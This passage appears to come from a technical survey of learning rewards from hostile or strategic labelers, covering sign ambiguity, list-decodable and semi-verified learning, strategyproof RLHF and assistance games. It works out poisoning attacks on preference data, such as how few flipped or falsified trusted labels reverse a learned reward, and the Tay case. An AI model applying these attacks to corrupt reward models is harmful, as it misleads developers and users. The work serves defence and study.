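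The argument assumes that the learner has no trusted data and no informative prior about the rewards or about who is hostile. If the developer knows that hardly anyone sincerely prefers careless medical answers, the learner can assume the careful reward and will usually be right. An attacker would then do better to imitate a more common preference, such as one for brief answers. The argument also assumes that the hostile sources behave like a coherent population. Sources that click at random don't, which is why they hardly moved TriTrust-PBRL's threshold, which lies where honest and reversed sources are equal in number.

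### A single demonstrator

With a single demonstrator, the learner has no majority to rely on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns her reward into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A learner that watches her can at best find out her policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

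Many pairs give the same policy. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward whatever p would do with its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R), and so −p(−R) = p(R).

A driver who always avoids a dangerous shortcut may dislike danger and plan well, or she may love danger and reliably pick the option that is worst by her own standards. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her on other roads would not show which is true. Every reward fits her behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and output the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the learner's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

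When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They prove that (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity in any programming language that can express the two negations briefly. Also counting running time doesn't remove the general problem, because some absurd explanations are still about as simple by that measure as the behaviour itself.

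Even a small difference in length between the two explanations could matter. If one were ten bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the other by about 1,000 to 1. But the shorter explanation need not be the true one. A program that picks the option with the highest reward is no longer than one that picks the lowest, and a reward for danger is about as easy to write down as a penalty for it.

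Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. For example, a person might want nothing at all and follow her policy regardless, or her only desire might be to do exactly what she does. They prove that these explanations are close to the shortest possible. They only conjecture that the true explanation is longer, because human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. For instance, a full account of how irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

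This conjecture is open to doubt, because a true explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If it is, the absurd explanations are no shorter, because they have to encode the same behaviour. Physics has absurd explanations too, such as a "law" that lists every event, and physicists still find simplicity useful. However, this objection does not affect the result about opposite rewards, where the two explanations differ only by a pair of minus signs.

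### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation alone. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

One such assumption is that people are roughly rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning a person's biases together with her reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner begins with a planner close to Boltzmann-rational and adapts it to fit someone who errs systematically. This starting point makes the learner favour the explanation that a driver is sensible over one in which he loves danger and fails to find it. Prior knowledge about the reward can also help, but only if it treats a reward and its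 opposite differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that its analysis stays largely the same for learners with such knowledge.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help distinguish between rewards that explain the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that she based her decision on the cards and ignored Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more plausible. The observer would still have to know which part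 of her thinking represents the cards, which is far harder to establish in a brain than in a program with named variables.

The sign ambiguity in a crowd's labels is the same problem, so the belief that most sources are honest is a normative assumption. Hosseini and colleagues state this assumption explicitly as a condition for choosing the right sign.

### Returning a short list

Let α = 1 − ε be the honest share. At α = 1/2 the learner cannot tell which of two rewards is right, but it may be able to rule out all the others. Charikar and colleagues therefore study list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is accurate. The aim is to keep the list to about 1/α candidates, or at most some power of 1/α, because the sources can form no more than 1/α separate groups as large as the honest one.

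Even when most sources are hostile, a learner can produce a short list of candidate reward estimates, at least one of which is close to the honest average. This works because hostile data that resembles the honest data shifts the estimate only slightly, while hostile data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster. Suppose the learner fits reward weights to each source separately, and honest sources' weights vary around their average with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If a fraction α of the sources are honest, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that at least one candidate lies within σ/√α of the honest average, up to constant and logarithmic factors. That distance is about 2.2σ when 20% of sources are honest and 10σ when 1% are.

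Their general theorem covers any problem in which each data point contributes a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl), provided the honest gradients do not vary too much. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex if the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the approach could in principle apply to comparisons. The theorem would not cover a neural reward model. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) cites a growing body of later work on list-decodable algorithms for other basic statistical problems.

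Keeping each person's data together helps here too. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) fits a linear formula to data in which only a fraction α of the batches are genuine, where a batch could be all the numerical ratings from one person. If each batch has at least about 1/α samples, the algorithm returns a list of order 1/α² candidates in reasonable time. With one sample per batch, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) gives an error of order σ/√(nα) for the best candidate, where n is the batch size and σ is now the noise in a single rating. When 20% of people are honest, this falls from 0.71σ with ten ratings each to 0.22σ with 100. Neither result applies directly to preference labels, because those are pairwise choices rather than numerical ratings.

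### Choosing from the list with trusted data

A robot that has to act on one reward must choose from the list. In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduce in the same paper, the learner also has a small set of trusted data. They expect that on the order of log(m) trusted points can identify the right one of m candidates.

Suppose the list has eight rewards, and the developer finds a pair of answers for which four rewards give the first a higher score and four the second. A reliable judgement of which answer is better eliminates half the list, and two more such comparisons leave a single reward. In practice she would need several judgements at each stage, because even honest people make mistakes.

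Choosing comparisons on which the candidates disagree would also help her. If two candidates differ only on a topic that makes up 2% of comparisons, she would need about 150 randomly chosen judgements for a 95% chance of testing that topic, but a single comparison chosen from the topic would test it. This only works if the hostile reward is listed as a separate candidate. A saboteur who lies about one small topic may stay close enough to honest people that the algorithm puts them all in the same cluster.

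Charikar and colleagues also explain how to turn a method that learns from a few trusted data points into one that needs none but returns a list of candidates. If three trusted comparisons would be enough to learn a reward, a learner without any can draw random triples from the untrusted data and fit a reward to each. With 20% honest data, one triple in 125 is entirely honest, so 375 triples give a 95% chance of including a good one. A good clustering algorithm might return a list of only five or so, and the length required by random sampling grows exponentially with the number of trusted points the task needs.

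### Finding good items with a mostly unreliable crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies these ideas to crowdsourcing. A manager wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as answers written by other workers. Each worker rates a random selection of items on a scale from 0 to 1. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, and α may be below one half. The rest may collude and know how the reliable workers behave. The manager rates a few items herself.

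Reliable workers may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but when she thinks one item is much better than another, they must also rate it higher on average. Their errors must also be independent. These conditions are mild enough that, on yes-or-no items, a worker who agrees with the manager only 60% of the time still counts as reliable, although the bound on lost quality is then about three times as large as for a worker who always agrees.

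The reliable workers should form one large cluster with similar tastes, and the crowd has room for at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. The difficulty is that two workers seldom rate the same items. If each rates 20 items out of 10,000, a typical pair has only a 4% chance of sharing even one. The algorithm therefore uses the whole table of ratings at once:

1. Put the ratings in a matrix with a row for each worker and a column for each item, and enter zero wherever a worker gave no rating.
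2. Look for a second matrix, M, that marks the items each worker would place among the best. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and it should give high values to items that the worker rated highly.
3. Limit the total of each row of M to the number of items the manager wants to keep.
4. Limit the nuclear norm of M, a measure that is small when a few patterns can account for all the rows.
5. Compare each row of M with the manager's own ratings and average the αn rows that agree with them best, where n is the number of workers.
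6. Turn this average into a definite set of items by random rounding, and try again if the set does badly on a further sample of the manager's ratings.

The limit on the nuclear norm lets the algorithm fill in ratings that a worker never gave. If M described the reliable workers perfectly, their rows would be identical and together have rank one. The algorithm can therefore combine the ratings of many reliable workers without knowing in advance who they are. The limit on row totals stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top ratings to half the collection when only a tenth of it is good.

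Without the manager's ratings, a hostile majority could copy the reliable workers' ratings and shuffle them among the items. The copies would look as consistent as the originals, so the impossibility argument would apply. The manager rates her items after everyone else has finished, so the hostile workers cannot adapt their ratings to hers.

### How much work it takes

Let b be the share of items the manager wants to keep, and t the average loss of quality she will accept. Leaving out constants, the theorem requires

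- 1/(b α³ t⁴) ratings from each worker
- log(1/(αbt)) / (b t²) ratings from the manager.

Neither the number of ratings needed from each worker nor the manager's work depends on the size of the crowd, as long as workers and items grow together. If both double, each item still receives the same number of honest ratings without any worker rating more items. The manager only has to choose between clusters, and if 20% of workers are reliable, there are at most five clusters, whether the crowd has 1,000 people or a million. If items outnumber workers, each worker must rate proportionally more.

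Suppose 40% of the workers are reliable and the manager wants the better half of the collection, with a loss of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the theorem's constants set to one, she needs about 160 ratings of her own, and each worker must supply nearly 20,000. Halving the permitted loss multiplies each worker's ratings by 16. The theorem therefore saves work only on enormous collections, because on smaller ones each worker would have to rate every item. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum for any method.

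The algorithm returns a set of good items, not a reward function. Steinhardt and colleagues note that one could recover approximate ratings by finding the best 10%, the best 20% and so on, and having the manager rate a few items at each level. A developer could then train a reward model on those ratings.

### When very few sources are honest

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the honest share can be. Their items have yes-or-no values, each reviewer judges r randomly chosen items, and an honest reviewer errs on each with probability p. The learner also receives the true values of some randomly chosen items. It can recover nearly all the values if

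α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

To see why, suppose reviewers judge the same ten items, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If honest reviewers never err and make up more than 1 in 1,024 of all reviewers, the true pattern must appear more than 1 time in 1,024, so the learner can discard every pattern that doesn't. At least one pattern can always be discarded, because all 1,024 cannot be more common than average. Combining these exclusions over every group of ten items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner uses the trusted values to choose between them. If honest reviewers make up 1 in 1,024 or fewer, hostile reviewers can make all the patterns equally common, so that the dataset contains no information.

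In a small example from the paper, every item has the value "true", and for each pair of items the learner has ruled out only the patterns in which the two values differ. This leaves two possibilities, that all the values are true or that all are false. This is the simplest form of the sign ambiguity, and one trusted value is enough to resolve it.

The method needs an enormous number of reviewers because enough of them must happen to judge each possible group of r items. The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of reviewers needed for 1,000 items.

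| Items per reviewer (r) | Honest share needed, no errors | Honest share needed, 10% errors | Reviewers for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | a thousand |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | a million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | a billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10³⁰ |

Only the first two rows are realistic for human reviewers. Meister and Valiant suggest a non-adversarial use, recovering the tastes of one group, such as students, from a market survey that did not record who was a student. A few students answer some questions, and the algorithm uses their answers to find the matching preferences in the survey. The same calculation finds honest people among saboteurs, since "honest" here means only agreeing with the trusted data.

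### Removing hostile workers with a few trusted answers

The learner needs far fewer people if several of them answer the same question. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, study this case for binary classifiers. They note that a majority can be wrong without being hostile, citing a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

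One method looks for questions that divide the crowd. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are honest and never make mistakes, and the other 80 are hostile. If more than 80 workers give the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is correct. Otherwise, at least 20 workers are on each side. The learner then asks a trusted source for the answer and removes everyone who was wrong, including at least 20 hostile workers. Four such questions are enough to remove all 80 hostile workers, who can avoid removal only by answering correctly.

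Zeng and Shen prove that a version of this works when honest workers sometimes err. For a given honest share, the number of trusted answers needed does not grow with the size of the learning task, even if 80% of the crowd is hostile. In another version, workers mostly compare pairs of items, and the learner needs far fewer direct labels. The comparisons come from an underlying score for each item, much as preferences come from a reward.

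However, the proof requires honest workers' error rate on every question to be below α/16, which is 1.25% when 20% of workers are honest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest person makes errors that rarely only if the two options differ in reward by at least 4.4. Comparisons between answers of similar quality would violate this condition, and the learner would remove many honest people for ordinary differences of opinion.

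### Reward models and compromised trusted data

Developers of reward models do not appear to have adopted list-decodable or semi-verified learning yet. The closest method in structure is low-rank reward modelling. Bose and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses it. The method trains a small number of basic reward functions on comparisons from many annotators and represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of these functions. A new person needs to make only a few comparisons, because the learner has only a few weights to fit.

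If the developer trusts the new person, this resembles using trusted data to choose from a list. But the method is meant for sincere people with different tastes. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the basic functions can still represent the honest reward when most annotators are hostile, whereas a list-decodable algorithm would.

Trusted preferences are also harder to define than trusted facts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that a preference question usually has no true label, because annotators may legitimately disagree. A developer who chooses whose judgements to trust therefore also chooses whose reward the system will learn. If a list of candidate rewards contains one from saboteurs and two from sincere groups with different tastes, a trusted set drawn from one sincere group will eliminate the other group's reward along with the saboteurs'.

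An attacker who can reach the trusted set needs only one false judgement among three trusted comparisons to select the wrong reward from eight candidates. Extra judgements help only while most of them are sound, as with labels on a single topic. The method therefore still needs an honest majority, now in the trusted set instead of the crowd, but the trusted set is at least small enough to guard.

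*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tests how language model training is affected when the trusted set is compromised. Its method, CW-PO, trains a weak model on a small set of human preferences and then uses that model to label the data for a stronger one. In the poisoning test, the researchers selected harmful examples with large reward gaps and reversed their labels. CW-PO remained stable when the human data was mildly unbalanced or noisy, but its performance fell when the data was heavily biased or poisoned. This is expected because the weak model's errors carry over into the labels it produces. The method also has no untrusted crowd to check the human data against.

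A targeted attack on the trusted set would take even fewer false judgements. If a developer spreads 200 trusted judgements across topics in proportion to their share of the data, a topic that makes up 2% of the data gets four. An attacker who falsifies three of those four, or 1.5% of the set, could make the trusted data support a hostile reward on that topic.

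## Labelers who misreport to steer the outcome

Some labelers have sincere preferences about how the system should behave but misreport them to get more of what they want, rather than to sabotage the learner. For example, a labeler who likes brief answers may pretend to hate detailed ones. Her true preferences still count, because the target reward here is the average of what all the labelers really want. The developer therefore shouldn't simply remove her, but should use a method that gives her no reason to lie.

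### Why averaging encourages exaggeration

Suppose a developer fits a reward to each of three labelers and averages them to choose between policies A and B. Two labelers prefer A by 1, and the third prefers B by 1.5, so the average reward is 0.17 higher for A. If the third labeler acts as though she preferred B by 3, the average is 0.33 higher for B. The switch to B gains her 1.5, while the other two lose 1 each.

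A labeler can exaggerate her preference without ever choosing the option she likes less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose reward for B is 1.5 higher than for A picks B 82% of the time, and someone whose reward for B is 3 higher picks it 95% of the time. The learner infers strength of preference from consistency, so she can exaggerate by picking B more often than the model predicts for her true preference.

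A labeler can also lie about features she doesn't care about. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues describe two labelers who each care about a different feature of an answer, with a weight of 1. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, and answer b scores 3/4 on the first and zero on the second. The learner adds the two labelers' rewards, which gives 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so it picks a. If the first labeler claims a weight of −1 on the second feature, the total for a falls to 1/2 and the learner picks b. Her own reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other labeler's falls from 1/2 to zero. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximize the reward of the least satisfied labeler.

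Pooling everyone's labels doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work on labelers who differ in ways the learner cannot see. In that setting, ordinary preference learning in effect ranks options by their Borda scores, and labelers can gain by misreporting. An obvious tactic is to vote against your favourite's main rival in every comparison, even when you think the alternative is worse.

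By misreporting, a single labeler can do the others a lot of damage for a tiny gain. Suppose weights cannot exceed 10, ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about rhyme, also with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Answer B scores zero for accuracy, 0.01 for rhyme and 1 for emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A totals 9.9 and B totals 0.01. If the eleventh labeler claims a weight of 10 on emoji, B's total rises to at least 10 and B wins. She gains 0.01, and the others together lose 9.9.

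Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from an example like this that one labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. That is true of the ratio between the two totals, but their proof adds up the labelers' rewards, while their definition of welfare averages them. If the developer caps the weights, the average loss one labeler can cause shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of labelers.

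### What strategyproofness costs

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' RLHF model, a labeler misreports by answering as if she had different reward weights. Her payoff is the learned policy's expected reward under her true weights. A weaker requirement limits how much she can gain by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives this weaker guarantee for groups that care only about how often the policy picks their favourite option.

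Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for any strategyproof method with k labelers, there is a case in which the average reward falls short of the best possible by at least (k−1)/k, on a scale where an option is worth at most 1 to anyone. This minimum shortfall is 0.5 with two labelers and 0.9 with ten. More comparisons don't help, because the bound holds even if the learner has the exact value of every reported reward.

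The argument relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It states that if a deterministic voting rule can select at least three different options and nobody can manipulate it, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. The proof has four steps:

1. Turn an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes an action, and each voter becomes a labeler whose reward is 1 for her first choice, just under 1 for her second and almost zero for the rest.
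2. On these problems, a strategyproof learner acts as a strategyproof voting rule. It must therefore obey one labeler or only ever choose between two options.
3. If it obeys one labeler, suppose everyone else ranks her favourite last and her second choice first. The learner picks her favourite, which gives an average reward of about 1/k, although her second choice would have given nearly 1.
4. If it only ever chooses between two options, suppose everyone wants something else. The average reward is then close to zero.

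The paper extends the bound to policies that choose at random, but that part of the proof appears to contain a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and two-option rules. As stated in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), Gibbard's theorem about lotteries also allows the mixture to include rules that let one person choose from a set of lotteries.

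For example, a learner could pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between her two favourite options. No labeler could gain by lying. In the proof's example, the labelers all have different favourites but share a second choice, so this learner picks the shared choice half the time. With ten labelers, the average reward is about 0.55, but the bound would allow only 0.1. The bound may still be true, because this rule would also fail in an example where each labeler has many favourites that no one else shares.

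### Deciding each feature separately

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). They assume the average feature values that policies can achieve form a box, so the learner can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.

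If every feature can range from −1 to 1, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its weight is positive and to −1 when its weight is negative. Each feature is then a separate choice between two options, and taking the median of the labelers' weights amounts to a majority vote on the sign. In the three-labeler example, the weights of 1, 1 and −1.5 have a median of 1, which stays the same if the third labeler reports −3 instead of −1.5.

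The algorithm also allows for uncertainty about each labeler's weights:

1. Fit reward weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each fit that probably contains the weights she reported.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median of every combination of weights from these regions.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over all these medians.

If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, this would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which may give a labeler some reason to misreport. Her gain is at most of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she labels and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies. The data must cover all possible policies because a false report could push the learner towards any of them. Most guarantees for offline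 learning only require the data to cover the best policy.

The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and another coverage factor. Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, and n is the number of pairs each labeler judges. The second term grows with the number of labelers. With ten features and 100 labelers, each labeler would have to judge more than 100,000 pairs to bring that term below 1.

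The first term vanishes as the developer adds labelers only if the median weight in the population equals the mean. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −3. The mean is −0.6, but the median is 1 however many labelers there are. The learner would maximise a feature that people dislike on average, because the median ignores how strongly people claim to feel, even when their claims are true.

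The box assumption is also demanding, since an answer can hardly be both very brief and very detailed. Without it, labelers can manipulate a median. Suppose the only options are a and b from the two-feature example, and three labelers have the weights (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6). The medians are 0.7 and 0.4, so a wins with a score of 0.55 against 0.525 for b. The first labeler prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.7. If she reports (1, 0) instead, the second median falls to 0.3, a's score drops to 0.5 and b wins.

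### When RLHF becomes an issue-by-issue vote

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem into two-option decisions. The deployed model faces a set of questions with two possible answers each, and a person's welfare is the sum of her gains over all the questions. In voting by issues, labelers vote on each question. Extra votes for an answer never make it less likely, and a vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so a labeler does best by voting truthfully on all of them.

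Ordinary RLHF can produce such a vote without anyone designing it. It fits one reward to everyone's pooled labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering every question the way a randomly chosen labeler would. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, this is voting by issues, so the method is strategyproof. For example, when seven of ten labelers prefer one answer, the effect is the same as giving that answer 70% of the time.

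If labelers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler always gains by exaggerating. Suppose one of ten labelers prefers answer A to answer B by 1 unit of reward. If she is honest, she picks A 73% of the time. By always picking it, she raises the model's chance of giving A by 2.7 percentage points.

RLHF is open to manipulation in one analysis and strategyproof in the other because the two use different assumptions about labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that how often a labeler picks an answer shows how strongly she prefers it, so she can exaggerate. In the other analysis, labels are deterministic, so a labeler can change only which answer she picks. The strategyproofness result doesn't contradict the (k−1)/k bound, because that bound comes from choices among at least three options that cannot be split into independent questions.

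The deterministic result also requires that people's preferences be linear in the model's features, that training questions have the same distribution as deployed ones, and that the model give answers in proportion to the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer would not meet the last condition.

Equal votes can also be unfair to a small group with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, a form of voting by issues in which each labeler has the same chance of deciding every question. In the worst case, it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, for example when a few people care a great deal about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. On four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because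 preferences did not follow that pattern.

### Making people act on their preferences

In a multi-principal assistance game, a robot serves several people who have different rewards and compete for its help. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the first of two papers with that title, studies a version in which each person gives a demonstration before the robot acts. The demonstrations then work like ballots, so Gibbard's theorems apply. If the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them, the only deterministic rules that nobody can manipulate are dictatorships and rules that choose between two outcomes.

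A demonstrator can also easily work out how to lie. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the average feature counts of all the demonstrations, so she can choose a demonstration that moves the average to where she wants it. If she wants the robot to drive six motorway miles per trip and two other people demonstrate two miles each, she should demonstrate 3 × 6 − 4 = 14 miles. Fickinger and colleagues find the closest feasible route by solving a least-squares problem over occupancy measures, which takes polynomial time. In a small grid world, the best demonstration they found was honest when the other person's preferences overlapped with the demonstrator's and dishonest when the two wanted quite different things.

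Driving 14 motorway miles is unpleasant for someone who would rather drive six. The second paper uses this cost in what it calls collegial mechanisms, in which people demonstrate their preferences through work that affects them directly. Each person maximises

β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's behaviour),

where β is the weight she puts on her own demonstration. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is her best strategy whenever β is greater than M. A false demonstration costs her at least β, and the robot's behaviour cannot be worth more than M to her. The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but in longer tasks this argument needs M to cover the robot's whole run.

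Even a smaller β reduces the incentive to lie. Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she does better to vote for her second choice and get 0.4. If she also receives the option she votes for, with β = 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her, compared with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for lying. The share of all possible preferences for which lying can benefit the voter falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

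The protection weakens the more often the robot acts because, as Fickinger and colleagues note, people then put relatively less weight on their demonstrations. A commuter who demonstrates for a week and then uses a self-driving car for ten years could well put up with a week of bad driving to influence how the car drives later. Having to drive the car herself also does little to deter a saboteur who doesn't care how her trip goes.

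The second paper applies the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

Honest demonstrations still leave out useful information, because they show only what each person likes best. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the second option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that rewards each person for an action only the first time she chooses it. This encourages her to choose the options in order of preference, which reveals how she ranks them.

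### Paying for honest labels

Clicking on an answer carries no such natural penalty, but a developer can create one with money. Peer prediction, which *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) traces to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, rewards honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that each person's payment depends only on her own report and those of her peers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) extends the approach to pairwise comparisons.

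In a simple version, a labeler earns ten cents whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer. If honest labelers pick the better answer 90% of the time, a label for the better answer earns nine cents on average and a label for the worse answer earns one. More elaborate schemes pay a labeler according to how informative her labels are about her peers' labels, so always giving the most common answer earns nothing. But the sign ambiguity remains, because if everyone reverses every label, the matches and payments stay the same.

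Trusted data removes that ambiguity. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study a scheme that compares some reports with a trusted evaluator's and pays for agreement. It pays a flat fee for the rest. The scheme gives stronger incentives for honesty than many peer-prediction schemes, even when it uses fewer trusted evaluations.

However, these payments don't deter a labeler who has more to gain from the learned policy. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification*, earlier work on peer prediction assumed that people neither gain nor lose from what the buyer computes from their reports. Someone who wants to steer the policy violates this assumption. In the earlier example, 81 flipped labels reversed the learned preference on a topic. At eight cents each, those flips would cost her about $6.50. If the reversal were worth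 $1,000 to her, each match would have to pay more than $15 to deter her. The developer doesn't know which labelers want to steer the policy, so it would have to offer everyone that rate, at a cost of over $120,000 for 10,000 labels.

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment directly targets the gain from the outcome by charging each person for the loss her report causes others. In the example with policies A and B, the third labeler's exaggeration causes the others a loss of 2, so she would pay 2 for a change worth 1.5 to her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such payments when fine-tuning language models on several people's rewards. The developer would have to express everyone's rewards in money and charge people who normally expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. The charge also wouldn't deter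 a saboteur who values the damage at more than the charge.

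## Assistance games with a possibly hostile human

Most of the methods so far collect people's data first and act on it afterwards. In an assistance game, the robot works alongside a person and keeps learning what she wants as it goes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition, usually shortened to CIRL. At each step the human and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward

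R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it by watching what she does. Since they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming either as a separate goal.

In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. At θ = 0.49, the robot would see two staples, infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each,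 worth 50. She does best by making one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 500 random rewards on a grid and found that a maximum-entropy IRL robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected reward.

In an assistance game, the robot's goal is whatever the human wants, so the human cannot be hostile to that goal. If she wants broken furniture, breaking it counts as success. Sabotage is possible only if the robot is meant to serve somebody else, such as its owner, while a visitor or someone with a stolen password gives the demonstrations. Suppose the owner values only paperclips. If a visitor makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the owner gets no paperclips instead of 92.

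### Why a better student is easier to mislead

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways for a robot to interpret a person. A literal robot assumes she is just doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes she is choosing her actions to teach. In the paper's example, the robot knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a teacher always walks on it to show the robot that it is allowed.

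Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees someone keep to the pavement. A literal robot becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden, and needs to see seven such walks to pass 99%. A pedagogic robot becomes certain after one, because it assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. This lets a sincere teacher get the point across faster, but it also lets a saboteur keep the robot off perfectly good grass with a single walk.

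An agreed code has a similar effect. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play T rounds together. Without a code, the bound on their lost reward grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on strings of human actions that stand for assistant policies, it grows roughly as √T. Ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound from 1,000 to 100 over 10,000 rounds. The bound is lower because the assistant switches to the policy it decodes without exploring first, so a hostile human who knew the code could install a harmful policy just as quickly.

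*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies problems in which a single time step can resolve all of the robot's uncertainty. This makes planning feasible while the robot is running, but if the human in that step is hostile, the robot gets no later evidence to correct its mistake.

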